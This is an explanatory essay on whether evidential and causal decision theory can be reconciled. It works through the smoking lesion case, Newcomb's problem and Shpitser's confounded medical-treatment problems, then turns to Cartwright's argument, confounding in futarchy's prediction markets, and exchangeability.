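# Whether evidential and causal decision theory can be reconciled, and what confounding shows about each

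## What do evidential and causal decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. The standard answer is that she should maximize expected utility. For each act open to her, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she values it) by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. She then chooses the act with the highest total. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both accept this rule but differ over which probability to use. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent does the act, while CDT uses the probability the outcome would have if she did the act, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence.

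Evidential and causal decision theory agree about most everyday choices. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. She values a pass at 1 if she studies and 5 if she has fun, and a fail at -8 if she studies and -2 if she has fun. Each outcome is worth more to her if she does not study, but she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.1, and not studying has one of -0.6. Because studying is both evidence of a pass and a cause of one, she should study on either theory. The dispute concerns acts that are evidence of an outcome but do not cause it.

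### The two formulas

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classical form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). For an act A with possible outcomes O, the evidential expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) · U(O)

where P(O | A) is the conditional probability of O given A, that is, P(O and A) divided by P(A). An outcome here includes everything the agent cares about. The formula measures how welcome it would be to learn that one is going to do A, which is why philosophers often speak of an act's "news value".

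Jeffrey's theory is attractive partly because its formula is simple and contains no causal terms. Schwarz points out that conditional probability has an exact definition, whereas many philosophers have regarded causation as obscure (Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" altogether). The theory also gives the same result however the agent divides up the possibilities, so she doesn't first have to find the "right" set of states of the world.

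The causal formula differs in one place:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) · U(O)

The expression do(A) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write both theories in this notation. They add that under either theory the agent also conditions on whatever she has observed before choosing. Much of the later dispute is about what she should count as observed.

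### Common causes and the smoking lesion

In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted an alternative explanation for the high cancer rates among smokers. A genetic disposition, they suggested, causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The explanation was wrong, but philosophers kept the structure and made a thought experiment of it. In the smoking lesion case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, shows the case in one line:

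Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Smoking does not cause cancer in this example, but smokers get cancer more often than other people because more of them have the lesion. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning a correlation between an act and an outcome that does not come from the act's effect.

The lesion also screens off smoking from cancer. If we know whether a person has the lesion, learning that she smokes doesn't change our estimate of her cancer risk. In symbols, P(Cancer | Lesion, Smoking) = P(Cancer | Lesion), and the same holds for people without the lesion.

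The graph also determines what an intervention does. The joint probability of the three variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes: P(L) · P(S | L) · P(C | L). Intervening on smoking removes the factor P(S | L) and sets S to the chosen value. This leaves the probability of the lesion, P(L), unchanged, so if an experimenter made randomly chosen people smoke, they would have the lesion no more often than anyone else.

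Suppose now that the lesion has probability 0.2, that 0.8 of those with it smoke and 0.2 of those without it do, and that cancer has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.01 without. Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer -1000. It helps to picture 1,000 people:

| | Smoke | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Without the lesion | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Expected cancer cases | 145.6 | 42.4 | 188 |
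| Cancer rate | 45.5% | 6.2% | 18.8% |

Half of the 320 smokers have the lesion, but only 40 of the 680 abstainers do. An agent who takes these frequencies as her own conditional probabilities gets, under EDT:

- Smoking: 10 - 1000 × 0.455 = -445
- Abstaining: 0 - 1000 × 0.0624 = -62 (rounded)

So she abstains. Under CDT she uses the probability of cancer after an intervention, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188 whichever act she sets.

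- Smoking: 10 - 188 = -178
- Abstaining: 0 - 188 = -188

She therefore smokes, and the margin of 10 equals the value she places on smoking. This step averages over people with and without the lesion in the proportions found in the population, which is the simplest example of what statisticians call adjustment.

Most people who accept the story side with CDT here, because the agent who abstains gives up something she enjoys without lowering her chance of cancer. Defenders of EDT usually reply that the population's frequencies are the wrong ones for a real agent, because she would know things about herself, such as whether she feels a craving. The figure of -445 depends on her having no such information.

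The table of 1,000 people does not by itself settle which theory's advice is better, because the same numbers would arise if smoking caused the lesion and the lesion caused cancer. In that case, intervening on smoking would change the risk of cancer from 6.2% to 45.5%, and an agent who followed CDT would abstain, with the same totals of -445 and -62 that EDT gives. EDT's advice would not change. Schwarz makes the general point that an evidential agent should not care whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates a disposition to it. Critics of EDT see this as the central problem, because the difference seems to be what a smoker would want to know.

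### The causal rule before the do-notation

Causal decision theorists had stated their rule well before Pearl's notation existed. In a May 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of state S given act A with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would happen". He argued that an act can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and that such evidence is no reason to act. His example was also a smoker, who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both.

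Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal and distinguished the two quantities by name. They called the evidential one "value" and the causal one "utility", and argued that an agent should maximize the second:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) · (desirability of O)

This works as long as there is always a fact about what would result from each act. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives an example of how it can fail otherwise. Suppose a person can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would win" and "I would lose" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the bet gets value zero, and a terrible bet becomes permissible.

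Brian Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981, reprinted 1988), in *Causal decision theory*, avoided the difficulty by a different route. Skyrms had the agent list the possible combinations of factors outside her influence, work out the expected utility of the act within each combination, and average the results by how probable she thinks each combination is. Lewis averaged over what he called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. If K stands for such a hypothesis, the rule is

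EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K and A)

P(K) is not conditional on the act. In the lesion case, the two possibilities can be "has the lesion" and "does not have it". Smoking is then worth 0.2 × (10 - 900) + 0.8 × (10 - 10) = -178, the same as before.

Lewis thought that the versions of causal decision theory available at the time shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Gallow largely confirms this. He proves that the formulas agree when it is determinate what each act would lead to, given some further assumptions about how one describes outcomes, and he treats the later versions based on interventions as members of the same family. The choice among them makes no difference to the two cases in this section. Proponents of any version could also make Lewis's complaint that Jeffrey's theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news".

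### Newcomb's problem

CDT fares much worse in the case that started the dispute, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

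| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of choice, and let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT, one box is worth 1,000,000q, because the million is there with probability q if the agent takes one box. Both boxes are worth 1,000,000(1 - q) + 1,000, because the million is then there only if the predictor has erred. One box is better when

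1,000,000q > 1,000,000(1 - q) + 1,000

which simplifies to 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005.

An evidential agent will therefore leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 0.95, the expected payoff is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. More generally, the agent takes one box if the million is more likely given one box than given both by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000.

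Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect which choice is better, because the contents of the box are already settled and the agent's choice cannot alter them. If p is her probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. A causal agent can still believe in the correlation while denying that a different choice would have put the million there. As Stalnaker noted, after taking both boxes she should happily bet that she will not get the million.

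Nozick gave another argument for taking both boxes. In Schwarz's version, a friend has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both whatever she saw, so the agent already knows her advice and may as well follow it. Those who favour taking one box reply that people who do so almost always leave with a million, while people who take both almost never do. Causal theorists accept this, but say it reflects who was offered a full box and doesn't show who chose well.

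People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's report that the people he asked "seem to divide almost evenly", with many on each side thinking the other side silly. When Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, readers who wrote in favored taking one box by 5 to 2. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Letter-writers select themselves, so the contrast may not mean much, but neither result suggests that one answer is just a careless mistake.

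### Two cases with the same shape

The prediction does not cause the choice, and the choice does not cause the prediction. Something else has to account for the correlation. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a graph in which every arrow is causal needs a further variable here, the agent's predisposition to take one box or both:

Choice ← Predisposition → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

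An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory likewise describes it as uncontentious to suppose that the choice and the prediction have a common cause. (The choice also affects the payoff directly, through the $1,000, just as smoking brings its own pleasure.) Apart from the extra step between prediction and box, this is the lesion graph with other labels:

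| | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Lesion | Predisposition |
| Act with a small sure gain | Smoking | Taking both boxes |
| Bad state correlated with the act | Cancer | Empty opaque box |
| Advice under EDT | Abstain | Take one box |
| Advice under CDT | Smoke | Take both boxes |

Many people would smoke in the smoking lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory recommends only the second choice, and causal decision theory only the first. If these people are right, each theory is wrong about one case. But they may be wrong. A causal theorist can argue that taking one box only seems right because the prizes are very large, and an evidential theorist can argue that nobody would really have the evidence the lesion case requires.

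A defender of the mixed verdict needs to find a difference between the cases that the two graphs leave out. How the correlation arises is a better candidate than how strong it is, since abstaining would still be pointless even if the lesion predicted smoking with 99% accuracy. The lesion causes cancer regardless of how the agent reasons, while a good enough predictor gets its answer by working out what her reasoning will lead her to conclude. An exact copy of her would also match her choice, for a similar reason.

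The statistician Ilya Shpitser argues that both theories fail because they can't express facts an agent needs. In his view, an agent using EDT can't express that a correlation is confounded, because the theory uses only probabilities. CDT can represent interventions, but only on separate acts, so it gives her no way to express that two decisions are linked because one algorithm makes both.

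## How does confounding mislead an agent who acts on observed correlations?

In 2013, on the forum LessWrong, Shpitser challenged defenders of evidential decision theory to solve four problems about whether to treat a patient. They could use the observed probabilities however they liked, but they could not use Pearl's do-notation or causal words like "confounder" and "effect". He thought these problems were a better test than Newcomb's because doctors actually face them, and patients die when doctors get them wrong.

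All four problems share a set-up. A new patient arrives from the same population as the patients in a study, and the doctor knows nothing else about her. The study is large enough that sampling error doesn't matter, and the doctor knows the correct causal graph. An agent who follows CDT uses both the records and the graph. An agent who follows EDT, as Shpitser understood the theory, has only the records, so she gives the treatment if the patients who received it died less often. (Defenders of EDT reply that a doctor's own decision is not a draw from the records, so their frequencies need not be her probabilities.)

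### A randomized trial

In the easiest problem, researchers give a drug to a random half of the patients. The graph has one arrow:

Drug → Death

The doctor should give the drug if P(death | drug) is lower than P(death | no drug). A coin toss alone decided who got the drug, so the two groups differ only by chance in age, health and everything else. Any difference in death rates beyond chance must come from the drug. In the notation of the previous section, P(death | do(drug)) = P(death | drug), and an agent who acts on the raw correlation gets the right answer.

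### Doctors who treat the sickest patients

Now suppose doctors used each patient's vital signs, which they recorded, to decide who got the drug. Vital signs also indicate who is likely to die.

Vitals → Drug → Death, and Vitals → Death

This is the smoking lesion graph, except that the drug may have an effect of its own and the common cause is on record. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 patients:

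| | Got the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad vitals | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Good vitals | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Of the patients who got the drug, 25% died, compared with 16% of those who didn't. But the drug lowered the death rate both among patients with bad vitals and among those with good vitals. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors gave the drug mostly to patients who were already in danger.

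The correct formula is the one used for the lesion. It averages the death rates over the vitals found in the whole population:

P(death | do(drug)) = Σ P(death | drug, v) · P(v)

where v runs over the possible vitals. Half of the patients have bad vitals, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 25% without it. The doctor should give the drug. This is back-door adjustment, so called because it blocks the "back-door" path that enters the treatment through its causes.

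The raw correlation is also an average over vitals, but with different weights:

P(death | drug) = Σ P(death | drug, v) · P(v | drug)

The raw figure differs only in using P(v | drug) instead of P(v). Of the patients who got the drug, 80% had bad vitals, so the raw figure comes from an unusually sick group. A doctor's decision to treat the new patient doesn't make her sicker, so P(v) is the right weight for her.

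The adjustment works because vitals are the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If the doctors had also reacted to something they didn't write down, such as how frail a patient looked, the formula would still give a number, but it could be wrong.

### The two-stage HIV study

Shpitser returned most often to a problem about HAART, a combination of drugs used against HIV. People on HAART can die more often than people who are not, because doctors give it to those who are already very ill. In his version, researchers assign a first dose at random. Some time later, doctors measure each patient's vitals and use them to decide who gets a second dose. The researchers then record who dies. The graph has these arrows:

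- First dose → Vitals → Second dose → Death
- First dose → Second dose, and First dose → Death
- Underlying health → Vitals, and Underlying health → Death

Nobody observes underlying health. (The vitals may also affect survival directly, which would not change the formula.) The doctor must adjust for the vitals because they influence the choice of the second dose, but she can't treat them as a fixed fact about the patient because the first dose affects them.

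Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the study has 2,000 patients and half of them get the first dose. Bad vitals follow in 40% of patients who get the first dose and 60% of those who don't. Doctors give the second dose to 90% of patients with bad vitals and 10% of those with good vitals.

| First dose | Vitals | Second dose | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Bad | Yes | 360 | 144 | 40% |
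| Yes | Bad | No | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Yes | Good | Yes | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Yes | Good | No | 540 | 54 | 10% |
| No | Bad | Yes | 540 | 270 | 50% |
| No | Bad | No | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| No | Good | Yes | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| No | Good | No | 360 | 54 | 15% |

Of the 420 patients who got both doses, 147 (35%) died, compared with 96 (23%) of the 420 who got neither. An agent who compares these rates concludes that the treatment kills people.

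To find the correct formula, start with the probability of a complete patient history. Write a₀ and a₁ for the two doses and v for the vitals. The probability is

P(a₀) · P(v | a₀) · P(a₁ | a₀, v) · P(death | a₀, v, a₁)

As in the lesion case, intervening removes the factors for whatever the doctor sets herself, here P(a₀) and P(a₁ | a₀, v). Adding up over the vitals leaves

P(death | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ P(death | a₀, v, a₁) · P(v | a₀)

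Statisticians call this the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. Unlike back-door adjustment, it uses the rate of bad vitals that follows the chosen first dose. With both doses, the risk of death is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19. With neither, it is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, so the treatment cuts the risk by more than half.

The doctor can ignore underlying health, which she can't observe, because of how the doses were assigned. The first dose was random, so it is unrelated to health. The second depended only on the first dose and the vitals, both of which are on record. So among patients with the same first dose and vitals, those who got the second dose are no healthier or sicker on average than those who didn't.

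A doctor who knows about confounding, but not about the g-formula, might use the back-door formula instead and weight the death rates by the overall rate of bad vitals, which is 0.5. That gives 0.225 for both doses and 0.425 for neither. She would correctly give both doses, but she would understate their benefit, because part of what the first dose does is to leave fewer patients with bad vitals. The error matters more if there is only enough of the drug for one dose:

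| Plan | Raw death rate | Weighted by overall vitals | g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.19 |
| First dose only | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Second dose only | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.23 | 0.425 | 0.48 |

The back-door formula favors the second dose, although the first would save more lives. An agent who relies on the raw death rates and can choose any of the four plans does worse. She gives only the first dose, expecting 13% of her patients to die, but 30% die, 110 more in every 1,000 than if she had given both.

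One of Shpitser's critics objected that it would be absurd for a doctor who has just measured a patient's vitals to ignore them. The critic is right about the second dose, because by then the doctor knows the vitals and can compare death rates among patients with the same vitals and first dose. The g-formula is for choosing a plan before anyone has measured the vitals. With these numbers the two approaches agree, because the second dose lowers the death rate in every group.

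But comparing patients with the same vitals would not show what the *first* dose does. Among patients with bad vitals who got the second dose, 40% died if they had also had the first dose and 50% if they had not. These two groups are likely to differ in underlying health, since patients whose vitals are bad even after a dose of the drug tend to be sicker to begin with. So the 10-point gap reflects both the effect of the first dose and this difference in health. Shpitser noted that even specialists in causal inference got this kind of case wrong until the late 1980s, so it is a hard test for someone working from correlations alone.

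### A common cause that nobody recorded

In the last problem, a hidden common cause influences the treatment itself. In Shpitser's deliberately odd example, people who eat feces may gain some protection against stomach cancer from the gut bacteria they pick up. But these people are not a random sample of the population, and whatever leads them to eat feces may also affect their risk of cancer.

- Treatment → Bacteria → Cancer
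- Hidden cause → Treatment, and Hidden cause → Cancer

Back-door adjustment can't help because nobody recorded the hidden cause. But researchers did record who had the bacteria, and two assumptions in the graph are useful: the treatment affects cancer only through the bacteria, and the hidden cause affects the bacteria only through the treatment.

Suppose that half the people in the study took the treatment. The bacteria are present in 80% of those who did and 20% of those who did not. The (invented) cancer rates are:

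| | With the bacteria | Without the bacteria | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the treatment | 25% | 42% | 28.4% |
| Did not | 10% | 18% | 16.4% |

The raw comparison again makes the treatment look harmful. To find its actual effect, the doctor works along the arrows.

She starts with the effect of the treatment on the bacteria. No common cause links the two, so the observed rates of 80% and 20% are causal. The effect of the bacteria on cancer is harder to estimate, because people with the bacteria are more likely to have taken the treatment, and so more likely to have the hidden cause. She can remove this confounding by adjusting for the treatment, which is on record. If everyone had the bacteria, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 17.5%. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 30%.

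She then puts the two effects together. With the treatment, the risk of cancer is 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 20%. Without it, the risk is 0.2 × 0.175 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 27.5%. The treatment therefore protects people, and she has shown this without learning anything about the hidden cause. In general, writing a for the treatment and m for the intermediate variable,

P(cancer | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₐ′ P(cancer | m, a′) · P(a′)

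This is the front-door formula. Every term on the right is an ordinary conditional probability from the records. The doctor relies on the graph to justify combining them this way. If the treatment also irritated the stomach lining, for example, it would have a second route to cancer and the formula would give the wrong answer.

### The same records can support opposite advice

A defender of EDT might hope that with enough data an agent could find the right formula from the probabilities themselves. In general she can't. Consider two graphs:

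A → B → C

C → B → A

Both graphs imply that B screens off A from C, and neither implies any other independence, so any set of records fits both equally well, however many patients it contains. But an agent who wants to change C can do so by changing A only if the first graph is correct, because in the second A is only a symptom of C. For example, if C is an infection, B a fever and A a high thermometer reading, cooling the thermometer won't cure the infection.

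Like the smoking table in the previous section, the table of 1,000 patients in the second problem fits two graphs. Suppose researchers had instead assigned the drug by tossing a coin, and nurses had taken the vitals the next day. The drug damages people's vitals, so 80% of treated patients have bad ones, compared with 20% of the rest. Every number in the table stays the same, but the correct comparison is now the one in the bottom row. The drug raises the death rate from 16% to 25%, and a doctor who adjusted for vitals would ignore the harm the drug does by making them worse.

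So the same table is consistent with a drug that saves 75 lives in every 1,000 patients and with one that causes 90 extra deaths. A real doctor would know whether the vitals came before or after the drug, but the joint distribution of drug, vitals and death doesn't contain that information. Even time order doesn't always settle what causes what, since in the lesion case smoking comes before cancer without causing it.

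Shpitser uses an analogy from Pearl to explain why observed probabilities alone don't determine the result of an intervention. Given a complete description of how light reflects off a cup, a programmer can draw the cup from any angle, but she can't work out from that description what the cup would look like if someone smashed it on a table. Observed probabilities correspond to the description, and an intervention corresponds to smashing the cup.

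Researchers in causal inference therefore ask whether an effect is *identified*, meaning that the observed distribution and the stated causal assumptions together determine its size. All four of Shpitser's problems pass this test, but many similar problems don't. Suppose nobody had measured the bacteria in the stomach cancer study. Half the people took the treatment, and 28.4% of them got cancer, which is 14.2% of everyone in the study. The records don't show how many of the other half would have got cancer if they had taken it. It could be none or all of them, so the risk with the treatment could be anywhere from 14.2% to 64.2%. By the same reasoning, the risk without it could be anywhere from 8.2% to 58.2%. These ranges overlap so much that the doctor can't tell whether the treatment helps, even with unlimited records and a correct graph.

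This example also shows a limit to Shpitser's argument. Causal language doesn't supply missing information, and an agent using CDT still needs some way to choose when an effect is not identified. Shpitser claims that she can at least state what she is missing. An agent restricted to probabilities could use the front-door formula if someone gave it to her, but she could not state the assumptions that determine whether it is right for a given study.

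### Cartwright and effective strategies

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made a closely related argument in "Causal Laws and Effective Strategies" (1979), well before Pearl developed the do-notation. She began with a letter in which TIAA, an insurer serving college teachers, said that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary commercial insurers. But buying a TIAA policy is not a good way to live longer. Cartwright argued that explaining the difference between effective and ineffective strategies requires causal laws as well as laws of association, which describe how often things occur together.

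Simpson's paradox is an obstacle to defining a cause as whatever raises the probability of its effect, as someone who wants to do without causal laws might. Cartwright's example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, which had accepted a smaller share of women than of men. When statisticians looked at each department separately, most of the apparent bias disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. So whether being a woman lowered an applicant's chances seemed to depend on how one grouped the applicants.

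Cartwright answered that a cause must raise the probability of its effect among cases that are alike in all the other causes of that effect, except those that the cause itself brings about. This explains why a doctor should compare patients with similar vitals if doctors used the vitals to assign the drug, but not if the drug produced the vitals. It also makes the definition circular, because we already have to know what causes what to decide which factors to hold fixed. Cartwright accepted this and concluded that causal laws can't be reduced to probabilities.

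Her argument doesn't refute EDT on its own, because a theory of rational choice need not define causation. But it rules out one answer to Shpitser's challenge, a purely statistical rule for choosing which variables to adjust for.

### Can prediction markets guide decisions?

People can make the same mistake without having heard of EDT. In 2025 bloggers and forecasters argued about whether this mistake is built into *futarchy*, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed around the turn of the century. Under futarchy, citizens decide democratically what they want and use betting markets to choose policies that would achieve it.

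The proposal relies on conditional prediction markets, in which organizers refund all bets unless some condition is met. For example, Tesla's board might open one market on the company's future stock price if it fires Elon Musk, and another on the price if it keeps him. If traders expect a higher price in the first market than in the second, the board fires him.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objected that such markets estimate P(A | B), when a decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)). Suppose firing Musk would slightly raise Tesla's stock price because his replacement would be slightly better. Traders have heard a rumor that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to destroy his wealth. If she fires him, the rumor is probably true, and she may damage Tesla in other ways. Traders will therefore expect a lower price if Musk is fired, even though firing him would itself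 raise the price. The chair's motives play the same role as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

The LessWrong user Anders_H raised this problem in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Its example is a presidential election in which confounding leads a society governed by futarchy to make the wrong choice.

Dynomight used an example with two coins to argue that removing the chair and letting market prices determine the decision automatically wouldn't solve the problem either. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and traders think there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. At the end of the week, the organizers flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads. They refund everyone who bet on the other coin.

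Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to pick now and wants heads. But suppose traders expect someone to discover the truth about coin B before the market closes. If a trader pays x dollars for a contract on coin B, there is a 59% chance that it turns out to be the good coin and she gains 1 - x. Otherwise its price collapses, the organizers flip coin A, and she gets her money back. Her expected gain is 0.59 × (1 - x), which is positive at any price below $1. A contract on coin A is worth at most 60 cents, so she will pay more for the coin she thinks is less likely to land heads.

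Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up the market to test this. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly bid coin B up to 90%.

Dynomight offers a proof that the organizers can't fix the problem by changing the payouts, at least while they refund bets on the rejected option. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if the market went ahead, but disagree about what would happen in the cases where the organizers cancel it. Both get their money back in those cases, so a given contract is worth the same to each of them under any payout rule, and prices can't reflect their disagreement. Similarly, the records in the stomach cancer study without the bacteria left out what the treatment would have done to people who never took it.

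In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that a decision calls for estimates of what each option would cause, while decision markets give estimates conditional on each option. His reply to Dynomight is about how much this difference matters. According to Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the bias arises when traders set a price before new information comes out and someone then uses that information to decide. To avoid this, he recommends that organizers announce a decision just before they make it and let insiders trade so that prices reflect what the insiders know. If nobody is sure when the decision will come, organizers can open a new market at each step, with "wait" as an option.

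Bailey's experiment partly supports both sides. As Dynomight had predicted, coin B's price was badly misleading for most of the time the market was open. But the organizers revealed the truth about the coin a day before the close, and Dynomight acknowledged, in a passage Hanson quotes, that the final prices did reflect causality. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the truth might come out on any day, or never. Hanson concedes that prices in that version can be wrong right up until the decision, and says organizers should not run such a market.

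The Manifold newsletter took a view close to Hanson's. It compared the coin market to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for elections but not usually considered a reason to give them up. It also noted that the example was artificial, since real traders never know that an option has exactly a 59% chance of success.

A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can arise without trick coins or secretive executives. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But suppose traders believe that a market would approve the statue only when the economy is strong. Approval is then evidence of a strong economy, so traders expect higher welfare if the bull is approved than if it is not, and the market approves it. The state of the economy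 is a common cause of approval and welfare, and it affects approval through the traders' own beliefs.

It is unclear how often this would happen. The result depends on traders sharing a belief about what approval means. If they thought that only desperate governments build bronze bulls, the market would reject the statue. The essay's evidence from real markets is also thin. It cites an internal market at Ford in which traders were too optimistic about some proposed car features, and suggests that they took Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. The essay calls this evidence circumstantial.

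Randomization would remove the bias, as it does in a drug trial. Hanson lists it among the solutions, and the disagreement is over its drawbacks. If a government follows the market 95% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, most of the confounding remains. In the essay's model, a policy that would be approved 90% of the time in a strong economy is still approved 88% of the time. The government could instead settle bets only when the coin decides and refund the rest. Prices should then estimate causal effects, but if the coin decides only 1% of cases, manipulating prices becomes cheap. By the essay's calculation, a contractor could risk nearly 160 times the value of a government contract on pushing up its own price and still break even, provided officials chose the bidder with the highest market price 80% of the time.

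## Can an evidential decision theorist handle confounding without causal terms?

Defenders of EDT answer Shpitser's treatment problems by distinguishing a doctor's own act from the acts in the records. EDT tells her to use the probability that the patient dies given that she gives the drug. The records show how often patients died when other doctors gave it for their own reasons, and EDT doesn't require her to set her probability equal to that rate.

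In the observational study from the previous section, doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with bad vital signs. Treated patients died more often than untreated ones, although the drug helped them. The new doctor hasn't seen her patient's vitals, so her decision to treat is no evidence about them. Half of the patients in the study had bad vitals, so she should assign a 50% chance that her patient does too, whether or not she gives the drug. The risk of death is then 17.5% with the drug and 25% without it, the same figures that back-door adjustment gave.

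If the doctor hears that her colleagues in the study have just given the drug to a new patient of their own, she should put that patient's risk at 25%, the raw figure for treated patients, because their choice is a sign that the patient is very ill.

One contributor to LessWrong described the misuse of the raw figure as selection bias. People who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but someone who has forgotten her bank balance shouldn't throw away her watch in the hope of being rich, because she is not a random member of that group. The contributor admitted not knowing exactly which group an agent *should* compare herself with. This is the weak point of the reply, because the doctor learns that a certain probability is wrong but not how to find the right one.

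### Is "I give the drug" just do(drug)?

Shpitser answered that if the event "I give the drug" obeys the same rules as the operation do(drug), the defender of EDT is using CDT in a different notation, and if it doesn't, she will get wrong answers. These rules include effectiveness (setting a variable to a value makes it take that value) and consistency (setting it to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing). He also asked where any textbook defines EDT in terms of what "I set".

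His critic replied that working out a probability and choosing an act are separate tasks. A doctor may use Pearl's methods to estimate the risk to her patient, just as she may use Pythagoras's theorem to estimate a distance, and then choose by EDT. The methods give her the right probability as long as nothing that influences her choice also influences the patient's health. This condition fails in Newcomb's problem, where EDT and CDT recommend different acts, so they are not the same theory under different names.

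The exchange included a medical case of the same kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients who test positive for a disease have it. The drug cuts the death rate of the ill from 40% to 20%, but it kills 5% of the healthy, none of whom would otherwise die. A predictor foresees what each doctor will do and sends patients to doctors so that 90% of those who get the drug are ill and 90% of those who don't are healthy.

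- Under CDT, the risk is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.40 = 20% without it, so the doctor gives the drug.
- Under EDT, the risk is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 18.5% with the drug and 0.1 × 0.40 = 4% without it, so she withholds it.

The contributor who proposed a case like this accepted that the doctor should withhold the drug. Causal theorists will call that a mistake, since her patient is already ill or healthy. This is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem and has nothing to do with misreading hospital records. Shpitser's dilemma therefore doesn't show that "I give the drug" always means do(drug), though it does show that EDT needs to explain why the two agree in ordinary medicine.

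### Judging which patients are alike

Statisticians had tried to give such an account long before this exchange. In "The Role of Exchangeability in Inference" (1981), Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick treated Simpson's paradox as a question about which past cases a new case resembles. They avoided the concept of causation, which they thought no one had defined well, and used exchangeability instead. A person regards a group of patients as exchangeable if no shuffling of the patients' names would change her probabilities for their results.

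They showed that the same table of numbers can support opposite conclusions, depending on what the columns record. If they record a treatment, recovery and the patient's sex, one should compare patients of the same sex. If they record a plant's variety, yield and height, one should compare the varieties without grouping plants by height, because height is part of how a variety grows. A new plant of unknown height is exchangeable with past plants of its variety, but a new patient of unknown sex may not be exchangeable with past patients who got the treatment, if men were more likely to get it.

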